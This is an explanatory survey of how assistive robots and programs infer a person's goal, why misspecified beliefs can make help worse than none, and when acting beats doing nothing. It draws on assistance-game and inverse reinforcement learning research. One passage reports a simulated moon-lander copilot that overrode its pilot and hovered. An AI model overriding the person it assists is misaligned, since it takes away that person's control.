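# When an assistant guesses a person's goal wrongly: how help can leave people worse off than no help

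## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

In research on cooperation between people and machines, an assistant is an artificial agent designed to help a person reach a goal without being fully told what the goal is. It may be a robot in the same room or a program on the same computer. Many assistants use goal inference, which means they observe what the person does, estimate what the person wants, and act to bring that about. A correct estimate saves the person time and effort, but a wrong one can leave them further from the goal than if the assistant had been switched off.

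*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that operates four doors, labelled A to D. A person wants to go through door C. The robot watches the person, infers that the goal is B, and helps with B.

The robot works from a candidate goal set, the list of goals it considers possible, which here would be the places behind the four doors. If the person wanted the window open, the robot could never infer it, however long it watched, because that goal isn't on the list. The robot also holds a belief, a probability for each candidate, which it revises each time the person does something. After a few ambiguous steps, the belief might be 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.05 for each of the others. A reasonable belief can still favour the wrong door, since a person walking to C may start out in the direction of B.

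Guessing a person's goal becomes harmful when the assistant acts as though the guess were certain, in ways that are hard or impossible to undo. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on the same belief about a person's goal, in a puzzle world of doors, keys and gems. One method draws a single goal at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and follows the best plan for it. The other takes the action that is best on average across all the goals still possible, weighted by their probabilities. When the quickest plan for the likeliest goal would have put another goal out of reach, drawing a single goal was less safe, while averaging kept both likely goals reachable. Averaging failed in a problem where the belief was inaccurate, whereas drawing a goal at random at least sometimes produced the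 right help.

### The assistance game

Researchers formalise this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one payoff but only the person knows what it rewards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a definition that later papers still follow. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once both have acted. Both players receive the full payoff R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ. The parameter θ encodes what the person wants. In the door example, θ could be one of four letters. The set of possible values of θ, written Θ, is the candidate goal set.

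Play starts with a random draw of an initial state and a value of θ, from a distribution that both players know. The person sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both players observe the state, act, see what the other did, and collect the same payoff. Together they try to maximise the expected sum

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, can give later payoffs less weight. Because the payoff is common, the robot in this model has no interests of its own to pursue at the person's expense. Whatever goes wrong comes from missing or mistaken information, or from poor planning.

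The idea appeared before the name. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treated the assistant's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) described what it called hidden-goal models, and a 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, which reuses the 2007 title, developed them at length. These models treat the person as part of the environment, with a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a player, who can choose actions partly for what they reveal.

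In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she barely prefers paperclips. If she acts as if alone, she makes two paperclips. Suppose also that the robot started with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely and assumes she is maximising the value of her own output. It can then infer only that θ is at least one half, and its average estimate is 0.75. It therefore makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The robot correctly inferred which item she preferred but overestimated how strongly she preferred it. If she had made one of each, her own output would have been worth 0.04 less, but a robot that took this as a sign that she valued the two items about equally would have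 made 50 of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so much depends on that belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit, for a turn-taking version of the game, that the robot's update depends on the person's whole strategy as well as on the action it observes. The robot therefore has to know what the same person would have done with a different goal. Its belief can also cover only the goals in Θ. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows that a robot that takes orders, but whose model leaves out something the person cares about, keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

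*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Θ, the set of possible goals, had around ten or fewer members in earlier assistance games. The paper introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan.

### Worse off than no help

For a person with goal θ, the effect of an assistant is a difference between two values,

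Δ(θ) = J with the assistant − J without it,

and the person is worse off than with no help when Δ(θ) is negative. The second term is the no-help baseline, meaning how well the same person would have done with the assistant absent or idle.

The door example does not necessarily meet this test. If all four doors start shut and only the robot can open them, opening B helps the person no more than standing still would, so Δ is zero. For the wrong guess to do harm, opening B has to leave the person worse off. It might lock C, for example, or B might swing into the person's way just as they were about to push C open by hand.

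Fern and colleagues list the possibility that an assistant's actions leave the person worse off than having no assistant as a complication of the general hidden-goal model. Their more tractable "helper action" model rules this out by assuming that the person takes up good help and ignores bad help, and that bad help does no harm. Their doorman game, in which a player crosses a grid of cells separated by doors, fits this assumption. Opening a wrong door is no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant never chooses to do nothing. In a second game, set in a kitchen, the player cannot ignore the assistant's actions, and the researchers barred the assistant from pouring ingredients because pouring is irreversible. With twelve graduate students as players, the assistants cut the number of actions by more than half on average in both games, but neither game allowed the most harmful mistakes.

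A well-built assistant should, on average, leave people no worse off than no help would, because doing nothing at every step is one of the strategies it can choose. If its model of the person and its starting probabilities are correct, and it picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, that payoff cannot be lower than the expected payoff from doing nothing. An average loss therefore points to an error in the candidate goals, the probabilities, the model of the person or the planning. This holds only if people behave the same way around an idle assistant as they do alone, and they may not. For example, someone might stand waiting for a robot to open a door that they would have opened themselves if the robot were absent.

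Help that benefits people on average can still leave some of them worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who forces a door open unaided gets a result worth 6, after accounting for the effort. If a robot opens the right door for them, the result is worth 10. Opening one door locks the rest, so if the robot chooses wrongly, the person gets 0. If 80 people in 100 want door B, a robot that always opens B delivers 8 on average, which is 2 more than people get unaided, but the other 20 people each lose 6. If only 50 in 100 want B, the average falls to 5, and the robot does more harm than good. An average gain may be good enough when one person uses the assistant many times and the stakes are small, because the gains and losses fall on the same person. It is a poor justification when some people lose so that others can gain, or when the loss can't be made up later.

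The house-building game has the same feature on a small scale. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that an action that helps in expectation will sometimes earn a negative reward. Under one of their training methods, most of the assistant's early placements were wrong and were penalised, so it ended up building very little. A simulated player completed 71.6 per cent of the house in 203 actions with this assistant and 70.8 per cent in 200 actions alone. Without the figures for the player alone, a reader could not tell that the assistant was contributing almost nothing. With an assistant trained by their best method, the simulated player completed about 80 per cent in 158 actions.

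Researchers use different baselines, and the choice can change whether an assistant appears to help or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same simulated player with and without help. Fern and colleagues compared assisted students with the best possible performance without an assistant. They point out that this understates how useful the assistant was. An assistant could even appear harmful by that standard while helping a real, fallible person.

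### Losing the goal and losing control

So far the only thing at stake has been the payoff. An assistant can also take away a person's influence over what happens next, and the usual measure of that influence is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced it in 2005 as a property of any agent that can act and perceive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, gloss it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". In the form that Du and colleagues use, the empowerment of a state s is

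E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is the uncertainty about S′ before A is known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the person might choose each sequence of actions.

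Suppose a person can bring about any of four outcomes at will. If they choose each a quarter of the time, the outcome is uncertain by log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing their action removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the assistant leaves only one outcome possible, the outcome is certain and empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment is also 0 bits if all four outcomes still occur equally often but chance or the assistant picks among them regardless of what the person does, because knowing the person's action then removes none of the 2 bits of uncertainty.

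Empowerment counts actions with the same effect only once. In the door example, A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening all four doors gives the person no more empowerment than opening B and C. With those two doors open, the person can be in any of three places, including the room itself, so their empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If all the doors start shut and a robot wrongly opens only B, the person's empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1, but they are no closer to getting through C.

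Disempowerment is a fall in this kind of influence relative to a stated baseline. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it for bystanders, people who share a space with the assistant's user. They add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode under a baseline assistant, then subtract the total under the assistant in question; a positive result is disempowerment. The same calculation works for the person receiving the help. One baseline suggested in the paper is an assistant that acts at random, which may already get in people's way, so a good score against it does not prove that a person has as much control as they would have alone.

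Yang and colleagues also drop the maximum from the formula and calculate influence from what people actually do. This is easier to apply to a running simulation, but it means that a person certain to walk straight to C scores zero, no matter how many doors are open.

They measure influence because a place can stay reachable even when the person's own actions no longer decide whether they get there. If the assistant alone determines when C opens, the person's empowerment falls, but a check on which states remain reachable would show no loss because the person can still reach C.

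A person can have control without reaching their goal, or reach it without having control. Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Carrying gets them to the right place, but they have no control during the trip. Du and colleagues allow that either kind of help may be appropriate, depending on the context, and someone who cannot walk might well ask to be carried. But carrying depends much more on guessing the goal correctly. If the person wanted to stay put, clearing the hallway wastes the robot's effort, while carrying them leaves them somewhere they did not want to be.

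A person with many options may still choose the wrong one or run out of time. Du and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with a copilot for a simulated moon lander. They trained it partly to increase the pilot's empowerment, which they roughly measured by the spread of positions the craft could still reach. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

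## How the assistant comes to believe in the wrong goal

The robot at the four doors makes its mistake before it opens a door, when it takes the person's steps as evidence for B. Researchers often call this kind of goal inference inverse reinforcement learning. The robot can calculate everything correctly and still become nearly certain of a goal the person never had.

### From one step to a new belief

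The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that the robot gives each possible goal before the person has done anything. The robot might treat all the doors as equally likely, or favour door B because most earlier visitors went there.

The robot then needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with a particular goal would do what this person has just done. That takes a model of how people act on their goals. Most researchers treat people as noisily rational, so that better actions for their goal are more likely but mistakes happen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula of this kind to interpret demonstrations, physical corrections, instructions in words and even the decision to switch a robot off. For a single action a by a person with goal θ, it gives

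P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, θ)).

Q(a, θ) is what action a is worth to someone with goal θ, counting what it makes possible later. The sum runs over every action a′ that the robot thinks the person could have taken. β sets how reliably people choose the best action: when β is zero they act at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best one. If a person has two possible actions and one is worth 1 more than the other, they take the better one with probability 0.6 when β is about 0.4, and 0.95 when β is about 3.

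After each action the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the likelihood of the action under that goal, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

b′(θ) = P(a | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) b(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the goals θ′ on the list. The new belief b′ serves as the prior for the next action. Because of the division, a goal gains or loses probability only in comparison with the other goals on the list.

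### A worked example with the true goal missing

Suppose the robot's designers mistook door C for a wall panel, so its list of possible goals contains only doors A and B. The robot starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each. The person is walking to C, which lies beyond B. Each step the robot sees has a probability of 0.6 if the person is heading to B and 0.3 if they are heading to A (the numbers are invented).

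One step makes B twice as probable as A. Five steps double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, so the assistant gives B a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97, even though B is false.

B doesn't fit the five steps very well. The probability that someone heading for B would take all of them is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The assistant still favors B because the corresponding probability for A is even lower, about 0.002. The update preserves the ratio between the two probabilities but not the fact that both are low.

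A figure of 0.08 is only a mild warning, since any long series of actions is improbable even under the true goal. It is more informative when compared with the probability under another goal. Suppose C had been on the list and each step had a likelihood of 0.95 under C. All five steps would then have had a probability of 0.77 under C, about ten times the figure for B, and with equal priors the assistant's belief in B would have ended at about 0.09. Without C on the list, watching for longer makes the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. After ten such steps, the odds on B are 1,024 to 1, even though the probability of the whole series under B has fallen to 0.006.

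### Which mistakes more evidence cures

Sometimes the robot has seen too little of the person's behaviour. The true goal is among the candidates it is considering and its model of the person is sound, but the person's first steps were ambiguous or they made a clumsy move. More observation will correct the error, provided that the candidate goals eventually require different behaviour.

More evidence does not correct misspecification, which is an error in the assumptions themselves. The list may lack the true goal, as in the example. The robot may also have the wrong model of how people err, or be wrong about which actions the person thought were available. In each case, the robot keeps interpreting new evidence using the same faulty assumption, and it can become more confident as the evidence accumulates.

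A different problem arises when a person changes their mind. Suppose they wanted B for the first five steps, then turned to A, and the likelihoods reversed to 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B. The robot needs five more steps to get back to even odds, and if it had watched fifty steps towards B, it would need another fifty. More evidence eventually corrects the belief, but a robot that assumes a fixed goal gives the oldest steps as much weight as the newest. It could discount older steps by allowing for a small chance that the goal changes at each step. People who are still learning what they want are harder to model, because their goal shifts gradually.

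### Testing whether any listed goal fits

A robot can look for signs that its list of goals is incomplete. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate β together with the goal, whereas most methods fix β in advance. If the person looks erratic under every goal on the list, the estimate of β is low for all of them. Bobu and colleagues treat that as a sign that the person wants something the robot cannot represent.

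The researchers asked twelve people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from the laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three concerns, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over the goals and settled on the lowest values of β, as it should.

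Then the researchers gave the same instruction from a different starting position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Paths that did not avoid the laptop still produced low confidence, so pooling all twelve demonstrations weakened the mistake but did not quite remove it. In a fourth case, people lowered the cup gradually, although the robot's formula favoured dropping straight to the table. One demonstration left the goal unclear, but all twelve together identified it. More demonstrations overcame the noise in people's movements, but they helped with the missing goal only because some people had kept the cup away from the person without also keeping it away from the laptop.

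The five steps towards door C would pass this test. They are too regular for someone who takes the best step towards B only 60 per cent of the time, but a robot that also estimates β can explain them by concluding that the person is unusually careful. With β at 3, five straight steps towards B have a probability of nearly 0.8, so B explains the steps better than before. The mistake becomes detectable only when the person walks past B.

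Bobu and colleagues also tested the idea while people were correcting a moving arm. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it could represent by the same amount. An inefficient push suggested that the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learned less from it. Twelve new participants corrected either the height of a cup or its tilt, and in half the tasks the robot had no way to represent what they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable. The other tasks showed no significant difference. Participants noticed less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it as significantly better at understanding them or at finishing the task, as one would expect when a robot can detect that a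 goal is missing but cannot work out what it is.

### Options the person never considered

The sum in the likelihood formula covers every action the robot thinks the person could have chosen, so the robot assumes the person considered and rejected each action they didn't take. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice, missing a cheaper packet nearby that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

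To see how much such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava. They varied the set of routes the person could choose from and the set the robot thought the person could choose from. The median loss was zero in every class of error, because the robot's belief usually didn't shift enough to change what it did, but some cases were very bad. The worst arose when each set included routes missing from the other and the best route was one the robot wrongly thought the person could choose. At the extreme, the robot took the demonstration as evidence for the opposite of what the person wanted.

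A fifth grid showed how an ordinary habit of thought could cause this. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. Another route avoided the lava by never going to that square, and the robot assumed that the person had considered it and turned it down. Its belief about what the person wanted was badly wrong and it acted worse as a result, though it was less certain than it would have been if it had known which routes the person had considered.

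People with disabilities or little practice often cannot physically carry out some of the options an assistant assumes they have. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone steering a robot arm with a joystick who wants to carry coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. Suppose the robot is choosing between two possible goals, "keep it upright" and "spill it", and assumes the person could have managed any path, from spilling nothing to spilling everything. The person's demonstration spills more than most of those paths would, so the robot infers that they want to spill the coffee. Similar demonstrations make it more confident in that conclusion.

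Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, when a person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the person's options can in the worst case become certain of the wrong goal, whereas one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. They therefore recommend that the robot compare a demonstration only with similar or simpler ones. Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long, because people avoid demonstrating what they don't want. In one of their calculations, a person can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and after fifty demonstrations the robot has at most a 29 per cent chance of having seen the flip.

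In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and robots that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey derived the opposite. Their proof assumes that people never err, while the simulated robots allowed for error and faced randomly drawn sets of routes, which may explain some of the difference. Because the evidence on confidence is mixed, the case for assuming too few options rather than too many rests mainly on the size of the worst mistake.

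### Small errors in the model of the person

People also depart from noisy rationality in predictable ways, such as overvaluing what is near or overestimating their control over chance. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared how much a robot's inferences suffer from such biases with how much they suffer from ignoring them. The inferences varied only moderately from one bias to another when the robot knew which bias a simulated person had, but became much worse when it assumed noisy rationality regardless. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. The robot assumes that they saw both, and infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

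No model of people will be exact, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns people whose possible actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick. However close the robot's model is to such a person's behaviour, the inferred payoff can be very far from the true one. But the person they constructed to prove this departs from the model only at the exact actions the robot happens to observe, which real people are unlikely to do.

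The encouraging result is a bound on the average error. If θ* describes the true payoff and θ̃ the inferred one, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, a further rise cannot make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but the biases they simulated gave results in line with the bound.

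They checked it on small grids and in a moon-landing game, with simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning to play. They also collected landings from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate these players then stood in for the human. The more closely the robot's model matched this program, the more accurately the robot inferred the landing site. These experiments are reassuring about ordinary biases, but the robot had to infer only a single number in each of them, and the imitation blended ten players into one.

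Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what a person should do. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be numerically close but make opposite behaviour best. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two sets of rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

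Measured this way, the robot is no longer guaranteed a distance below 1 if the person's behaviour may differ from the noisily rational model by any amount. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about how the world responds to actions, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, and payoffs that far apart are almost unrelated. A wrong value of β, by contrast, does not change the ranking, but this assumes that the robot knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation. If it has seen only five steps, a robot that sets β too high will still become certain too soon.

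The two papers answer different questions. Hong and colleagues bound the average error under conditions that rule out difficult cases, including an assumption that only one payoff fits the data best. Skalse and Abate ask what can be guaranteed when almost any payoff is possible. A robot choosing among a few doors may never face their worst cases. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the set of payoffs might avoid some of these cases, as long as the set includes the true payoff. This brings back the problem of door C, because a smaller set protects against small errors in the model but is more likely to leave out what the person wants.

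An assistant can also try to infer people's biases along with their goals. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built one that does this while advising on planning a day trip and on managing stock. With simulated users, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases. Their assistant still depends on a list of possible goals and biases, and a real person may have one that the designers did not think of.

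### What behaviour alone cannot settle

If a person could have any bias at all, an assistant cannot infer their goal from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The assistant sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any R, some planner would produce that behaviour. Someone who walks to door C may want C and plan well, may want above all to avoid C but always choose what they want least, or may want nothing and walk there anyway.

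Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd explanations, because these are among the simplest. A planner that ignores rewards and reproduces the observed behaviour needs little description beyond the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds hardly anything to the description, so an explanation with the exact opposite of the true goal is about as simple as the true one. Watching the person in more places doesn't help either, since the reversed planner and reward also fit what the person does there. The argument depends on what counts as a "reasonable" language for measuring simplicity, which has no agreed definition, but the problem does not seem to come from one odd choice of language.

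Working systems infer goals by assuming something about how people choose their actions, usually that they are noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems, but their result means that observing behaviour alone can never justify the assumption. It has to come from another source, such as people's shared judgements about when someone is acting irrationally.

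Even with the right model of how people plan, an assistant can be unable to tell which of several goals a person has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two payoffs can lead to the same best behaviour, so an assistant cannot tell them apart by watching someone who always acts optimally. A noisily rational person reveals more, because their mistakes show which alternatives they consider nearly as good. If the assistant has the correct model and knows exactly how such a person behaves in an environment, all the payoffs that fit that behaviour give the same ranking of every way of behaving there.

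The remaining ambiguity can matter once the environment changes. Someone who walks to C every morning may want to be in the garden behind it, or may only want some fresh air. While C opens normally, the robot can help without knowing which. If C jams, a person who wants to be in the garden needs another way in, but a person who only wants fresh air would be content with an open window.

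## When acting on a guess is worse than doing nothing

A wrong guess about someone's goal does no harm until the assistant acts on it. Before acting, the assistant needs to compare how well the person would do on average with its help and how well they would do alone. That comparison gives the minimum confidence the assistant needs in its guess before it acts.

### How sure the assistant has to be

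Let p be the probability that the assistant's guess is right. Let r be the value to the person of right help, w the value of wrong help and v the value of what they would achieve alone. Acting is worth p r + (1 − p) w on average, so it beats doing nothing when

p > p* = (v − w) / (r − w).

The formula assumes that right help is better than no help and wrong help is worse. Suppose the person would get 0.6 alone, 1 with the right help and 0 with the wrong help. Then p* is 0.6, and a robot that is 55 per cent sure should leave the door shut, even though its guess is more likely right than wrong. If wrong help would still leave the person with 0.5, perhaps because they can turn back, p* falls to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, because a mistake does less harm. If wrong help would leave the person no worse off than no help, p* is zero and any chance of being right justifies trying.

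The threshold also depends on how capable the person is. If wrong help is again worth 0, someone who would get 0.9 alone gains only from an assistant that is more than 90 per cent sure, while someone who would get 0.3 alone gains from one that is 40 per cent sure.

This reasoning goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to open their calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the person wanted this. Horvitz gave inaction two values, because leaving someone alone is worse when they wanted help. If inaction is worth v₁ to a person who has the goal and v₀ to a person who does not, setting the averages for acting and not acting equal gives

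p* = (v₀ − w) / [(v₀ − w) + (r − v₁)].

Here v₀ − w is the loss from acting when the person did not want it, and r − v₁ is the loss from not acting when they did want it. When v₀ and v₁ are equal, this reduces to the simpler formula. If someone is concentrating on another task, an unwanted calendar window disturbs them more, so w falls and the threshold rises. A bigger screen raises w and lowers the threshold, because the window covers less of what they are doing. If the person is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is a greater loss, so the threshold falls.

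LookOut could also ask the user before acting. An unwanted question usually does less damage than an unwanted action, but asking first is usually a little worse than doing what the person wanted. Horvitz therefore used two thresholds. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones and acted at high ones. If questions were too disruptive, asking would never be the best choice and there would be no middle range. Users could set both thresholds themselves.

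An assistant can lower its threshold for acting by making its mistakes less harmful. When LookOut could not work out which day a message referred to, it opened a view of the most likely week and let the person choose. Advice that a person can refuse also limits the harm of a wrong guess. Suppose wrong help is worth 0 if the person accepts it, but they reject nine wrong suggestions in ten and carry on alone. A wrong suggestion then leaves them with 0.54 on average, and if they always accept right ones, p* drops from 0.6 to about 0.13.

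De Peuter and Kaski argue that an assistant that makes decisions itself has to be more cautious, because it cannot rely on the person to stop a bad one. In their stock-management simulation, people earned 123.7 on average alone, 185.5 with advice, and between 163 and 166 with assistants that made decisions in their place. They add that advice is safe only if people are likely to reject bad suggestions, and that some biases could lead people to follow them.

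### Serving the likeliest goal or weighing them all

Many simple assistants pick the most likely goal and help with it. Suppose there are three possible goals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the values are again 1 for the right help, 0 for the wrong help and 0.6 when the person acts alone. Such an assistant gives the person an average value of 0.4, a third less than they would get without it. An assistant that compares expected values would do nothing, because no kind of help has an expected value above 0.4, while acting alone gives the person 0.6.

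The two assistants can share the same belief. The one that serves the most likely goal uses only the order of the probabilities, so it would act the same way if they were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It also does worse as the list of goals grows. With ten goals about equally likely, the most likely one may have a probability barely above 0.1. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* tested, among other methods, choosing a goal at random in proportion to the belief. In the three-goal example, this would do even worse than serving the most likely goal, because it is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.34, rather than 0.4.

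Weighing all the goals can also lead to an action that is not the best one for any of them. Suppose the robot could open a side passage worth 0.7 whichever of the three goals the person has. For each goal, opening the right door is worth 1, so an assistant that settles on one goal never chooses the passage. But the passage is the best choice when averaged over all three goals.

*NOPA* (2023), a system for helping in simulated homes, builds this weighing into the helper's reward. The reward is the probability, according to the helper's current belief, that the state of the world satisfies the person's goal, minus a penalty for the helper's action. An action that would be useful only for an unlikely goal may raise that probability by less than the penalty.

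Acting on the most likely guess is reasonable when wrong help does no harm, because p*, the probability above which acting beats doing nothing, is then zero. Fern and colleagues proved that a simple rule works well in their "helper action" model, which makes this assumption. At each step, the assistant discards any goals that the person's actions have ruled out. For each way it could help, it adds up the starting probabilities of the remaining goals that the help would suit, then offers the help with the highest total. Whenever the person declines, the total probability of the remaining goals falls by at least half. If the true goal started with probability q, the person can therefore decline at most log₂(1/q) times.

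The average number of declined offers across goals is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities, which is about 1.6 for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, the limit rises by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Starting from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would raise the limit to about 2.1, so even a badly overconfident assistant would be only slightly more annoying, as long as it gives every goal some probability. If the true goal has a starting probability of zero, as door C did, the limit is infinite. The proof limits only the number of wasted offers, not the damage a wrong guess would do elsewhere, because the model allows no harmful help.

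### Why ideal help should not hurt on average

As the opening section argued, an assistant that weighs expected values correctly should never leave people worse off on average, because it could always do nothing instead. Let V(σ) be the average payoff, over the goals people actually have, when the assistant follows strategy σ. If σ* is the best available strategy and doing nothing is one of the strategies available, then

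V(σ*) ≥ V(idle) = V(alone).

The equality holds if an idle assistant leaves the person exactly as they were.

Some advocates of designing machines around uncertain human goals claim that this approach can guarantee benefits to people. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* describes a machine that aims to satisfy one person's preferences. The machine is explicitly uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns from the person, who acts roughly in line with them. According to the article, if machines solve this problem, they are "guaranteed to be beneficial to us". Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, likewise treats uncertainty about people's objectives as crucial to building provably beneficial machines.

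Much depends on whether the machine solves the problem. It also needs the right amount of uncertainty. The robot that gave door B a probability of 0.97 when the person wanted C was still uncertain, but it would have acted on that guess at any threshold below 0.97.

**Doing nothing has to be possible.** Fern and colleagues note that an assistant's actions typically include doing nothing. Sometimes an equivalent is available, as in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), which studies a robot that intercepts each of a person's choices and can replace it with another. The robot can always match the person's unaided results by passing every choice through unchanged. Doing nothing is impossible if designers require the assistant to intervene at every step. It can also become impossible partway through a task. A robot asked to help carry a table can decline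 to lift its end, but once the table is in the air, letting go is no longer the same as never having helped.

**Doing nothing is equivalent to having no assistant only if an idle assistant doesn't change how the person acts.** A driver may check the mirrors less often because the car has a warning system, even if the system stays silent. Suppose someone would score 0.6 without a robot but only 0.4 beside an idle one, because they keep waiting for it to do something. If the robot's best help would raise the score to 0.5, it should help, but the person would still have been better off without the robot.

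**The assistant's beliefs have to be correct.** These beliefs include the possible goals, their probabilities and the model of how people act on them, so every kind of misspecification described in the previous section can break the argument. Chan and colleagues give another case, in which people are still learning what they like. The person repeatedly chooses between options and sees how good each result is, but the robot sees only the choices. If the person chooses the best option most often, the robot can pick whichever option they have chosen most, and the pair will eventually settle on the best one. But suppose one option has a known value and the other an unknown one, and the person always takes whichever has looked better so far. An unlucky early result can make them abandon the unknown option even when it is better. The robot mistakes the repeated choice of the known option for a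 settled preference and repeats it, so neither of them tries the unknown option again.

Chan and colleagues proved that this can happen, but their proof does not show that the robot leaves the person worse off than before, because a person who never experiments can get stuck in the same way alone. They also proved that a robot can prevent this by occasionally trying every option itself, as long as the person most often chooses the option with the best average result so far. Copying the person's favourite gives up that chance to help, even though it looks cautious.

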